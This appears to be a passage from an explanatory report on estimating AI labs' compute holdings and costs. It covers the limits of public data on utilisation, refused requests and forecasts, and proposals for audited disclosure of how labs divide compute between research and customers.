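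Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure was for whole buildings rather than just computing equipment. It is 90% confident that OpenAI had between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100-equivalents, taking into account all its uncertainties except the one about the Microsoft chips.

Whether to count Microsoft's chips in OpenAI's total depends on the definition. OpenAI did not pay for them, and Epoch AI leaves them out. But Anthropic does pay for the chips its cloud partners use to sell Claude, and Epoch AI includes those in Anthropic's total. Comparing the two totals therefore makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if Epoch AI counted both the same way.

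The spending check gives an odder result for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's stock of chips grew from 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million during 2025, a year in which the company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute. If the stock averaged 700,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic paid $1.11 an hour for each, less than the lowest price in the SemiAnalysis surveys.

Anthropic may have received most of its chips late in the year. If its stock of chips grew by the same percentage each month, the implied price rises to $1.38. Anthropic also rents many Amazon and Google chips, which are usually cheaper than Nvidia's for the same speed. Or the OpenAI memo may have overstated Anthropic's capacity. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic has not published its capacity for the end of 2025.

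### What no public source shows

Even an exact count of a lab's chips would not show how busy they are, how the lab currently divides them between customers and research, how many requests it refuses or how much demand it had expected. Suppose three labs each have 100 chips, pay the same compute bill, sell 30 units of service a day and limit their subscribers' usage. A busy chip serves one unit a day.

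| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for customers | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Idle chips for customers | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Chips for research | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Idle chips for research | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Paid units refused | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Three hypothetical labs could have identical filed accounts, data centres and rate limits even if only one were short of compute, so an outsider couldn't tell which one it was. Lab A would sell 15 more units if it had 15 more chips for customers. Lab B would sell no more with extra chips, because it already has idle ones and uses rate limits only to protect its margins. Lab C refuses as many orders as Lab A but could fill them all with idle research chips.

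Utilisation figures would distinguish Lab A from Lab C, but a single average would not be enough, because a lab needs enough chips to meet demand at noon even if some can sit idle at midnight. A lab could also report every chip as occupied while its software uses only a small fraction of their speed, as seems to have happened at Colossus 1.

Outsiders have some estimates of how labs split computing power between customers and research, such as the roughly even division at OpenAI in 2025. These estimates cover six months or a year and come from reported or estimated costs, so they can't show how a lab divided its chips in a week when it was turning customers away.

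Refused requests would be the most direct measure of unmet demand, but companies would have to count them carefully. If a program tries five times before giving up, a simple count would include five refusals for one piece of work. Customers who have learned to stay below their limit wouldn't appear in the count. Companies would also need to separate people who were ready to pay the posted price from subscribers who had used up a flat-rate allowance.

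Internal forecasts would show whether a lab misjudged demand or tried to order enough chips and couldn't get them.

Without these facts, outsiders can't confirm that a lab is "compute-constrained", because the claim is about what the lab would do with more chips. They can still find evidence for or against the claim, such as Anthropic's higher limits after the Colossus 1 deal.

Giving an outside evaluator access to internal data only partly solves the problem. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

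### A proposal to publish compute by use

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all the compute they use and regularly publish how they divide it. They want to slow AI development by having companies move compute from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research, and they want competitors and the public to be able to verify the change.

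Each company would keep a database of its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, who started each job, and other details that depend on the kind of work. The company would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs using AI and human review, and estimate how much compute was idle. It might publish the result every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check it.

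In an invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. The rest goes to safeguards, safety research and other small uses. After the company slows its capabilities research, customers get 51%, so it could serve about 2.7 times as much demand without buying more chips. Disclosing such a breakdown would therefore help outsiders judge whether a lab's shortage comes from how it divides its compute.

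In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

Dean and Larsen doubt that the simpler version of their scheme could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company could label capabilities research as something else, or run it on another company's chips. Executives might lie, or staff might hide work from them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would need to check both that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that it has no hidden ones.

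Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. This is a prediction about a proposed system, not a measured result. If the 6% is a share of total compute, a company that reports using 19% for customers could be using anywhere from 13% to 25%. That is accurate enough to show that research gets most of the chips. It is much less helpful for idle compute, because a reported 7% could mean anywhere from 1% to 13%.

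Anthropic has described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor figures such as how it divides its compute.

The main missing fact the scheme would supply is the split between customers and research. Fortnightly reports would also show whether a lab gives customers more chips when demand rises or tightens their limits instead. The scheme would measure utilisation only partly. Its idle category covers spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work, but an inefficient job that occupies a chip for an hour counts as a full hour of use.

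The scheme would not count rejected requests, because it records work that ran, and a rejected request uses almost no compute. A company could report rejected requests separately, since its systems have to identify a request to reject it.

The scheme would not reveal forecasts either, and companies have good reason to keep current ones from competitors and suppliers. Old forecasts are less sensitive, so at the end of 2027 a lab could publish how much compute it had expected to need in 2026, how much it had tried to order and how much had arrived on time.
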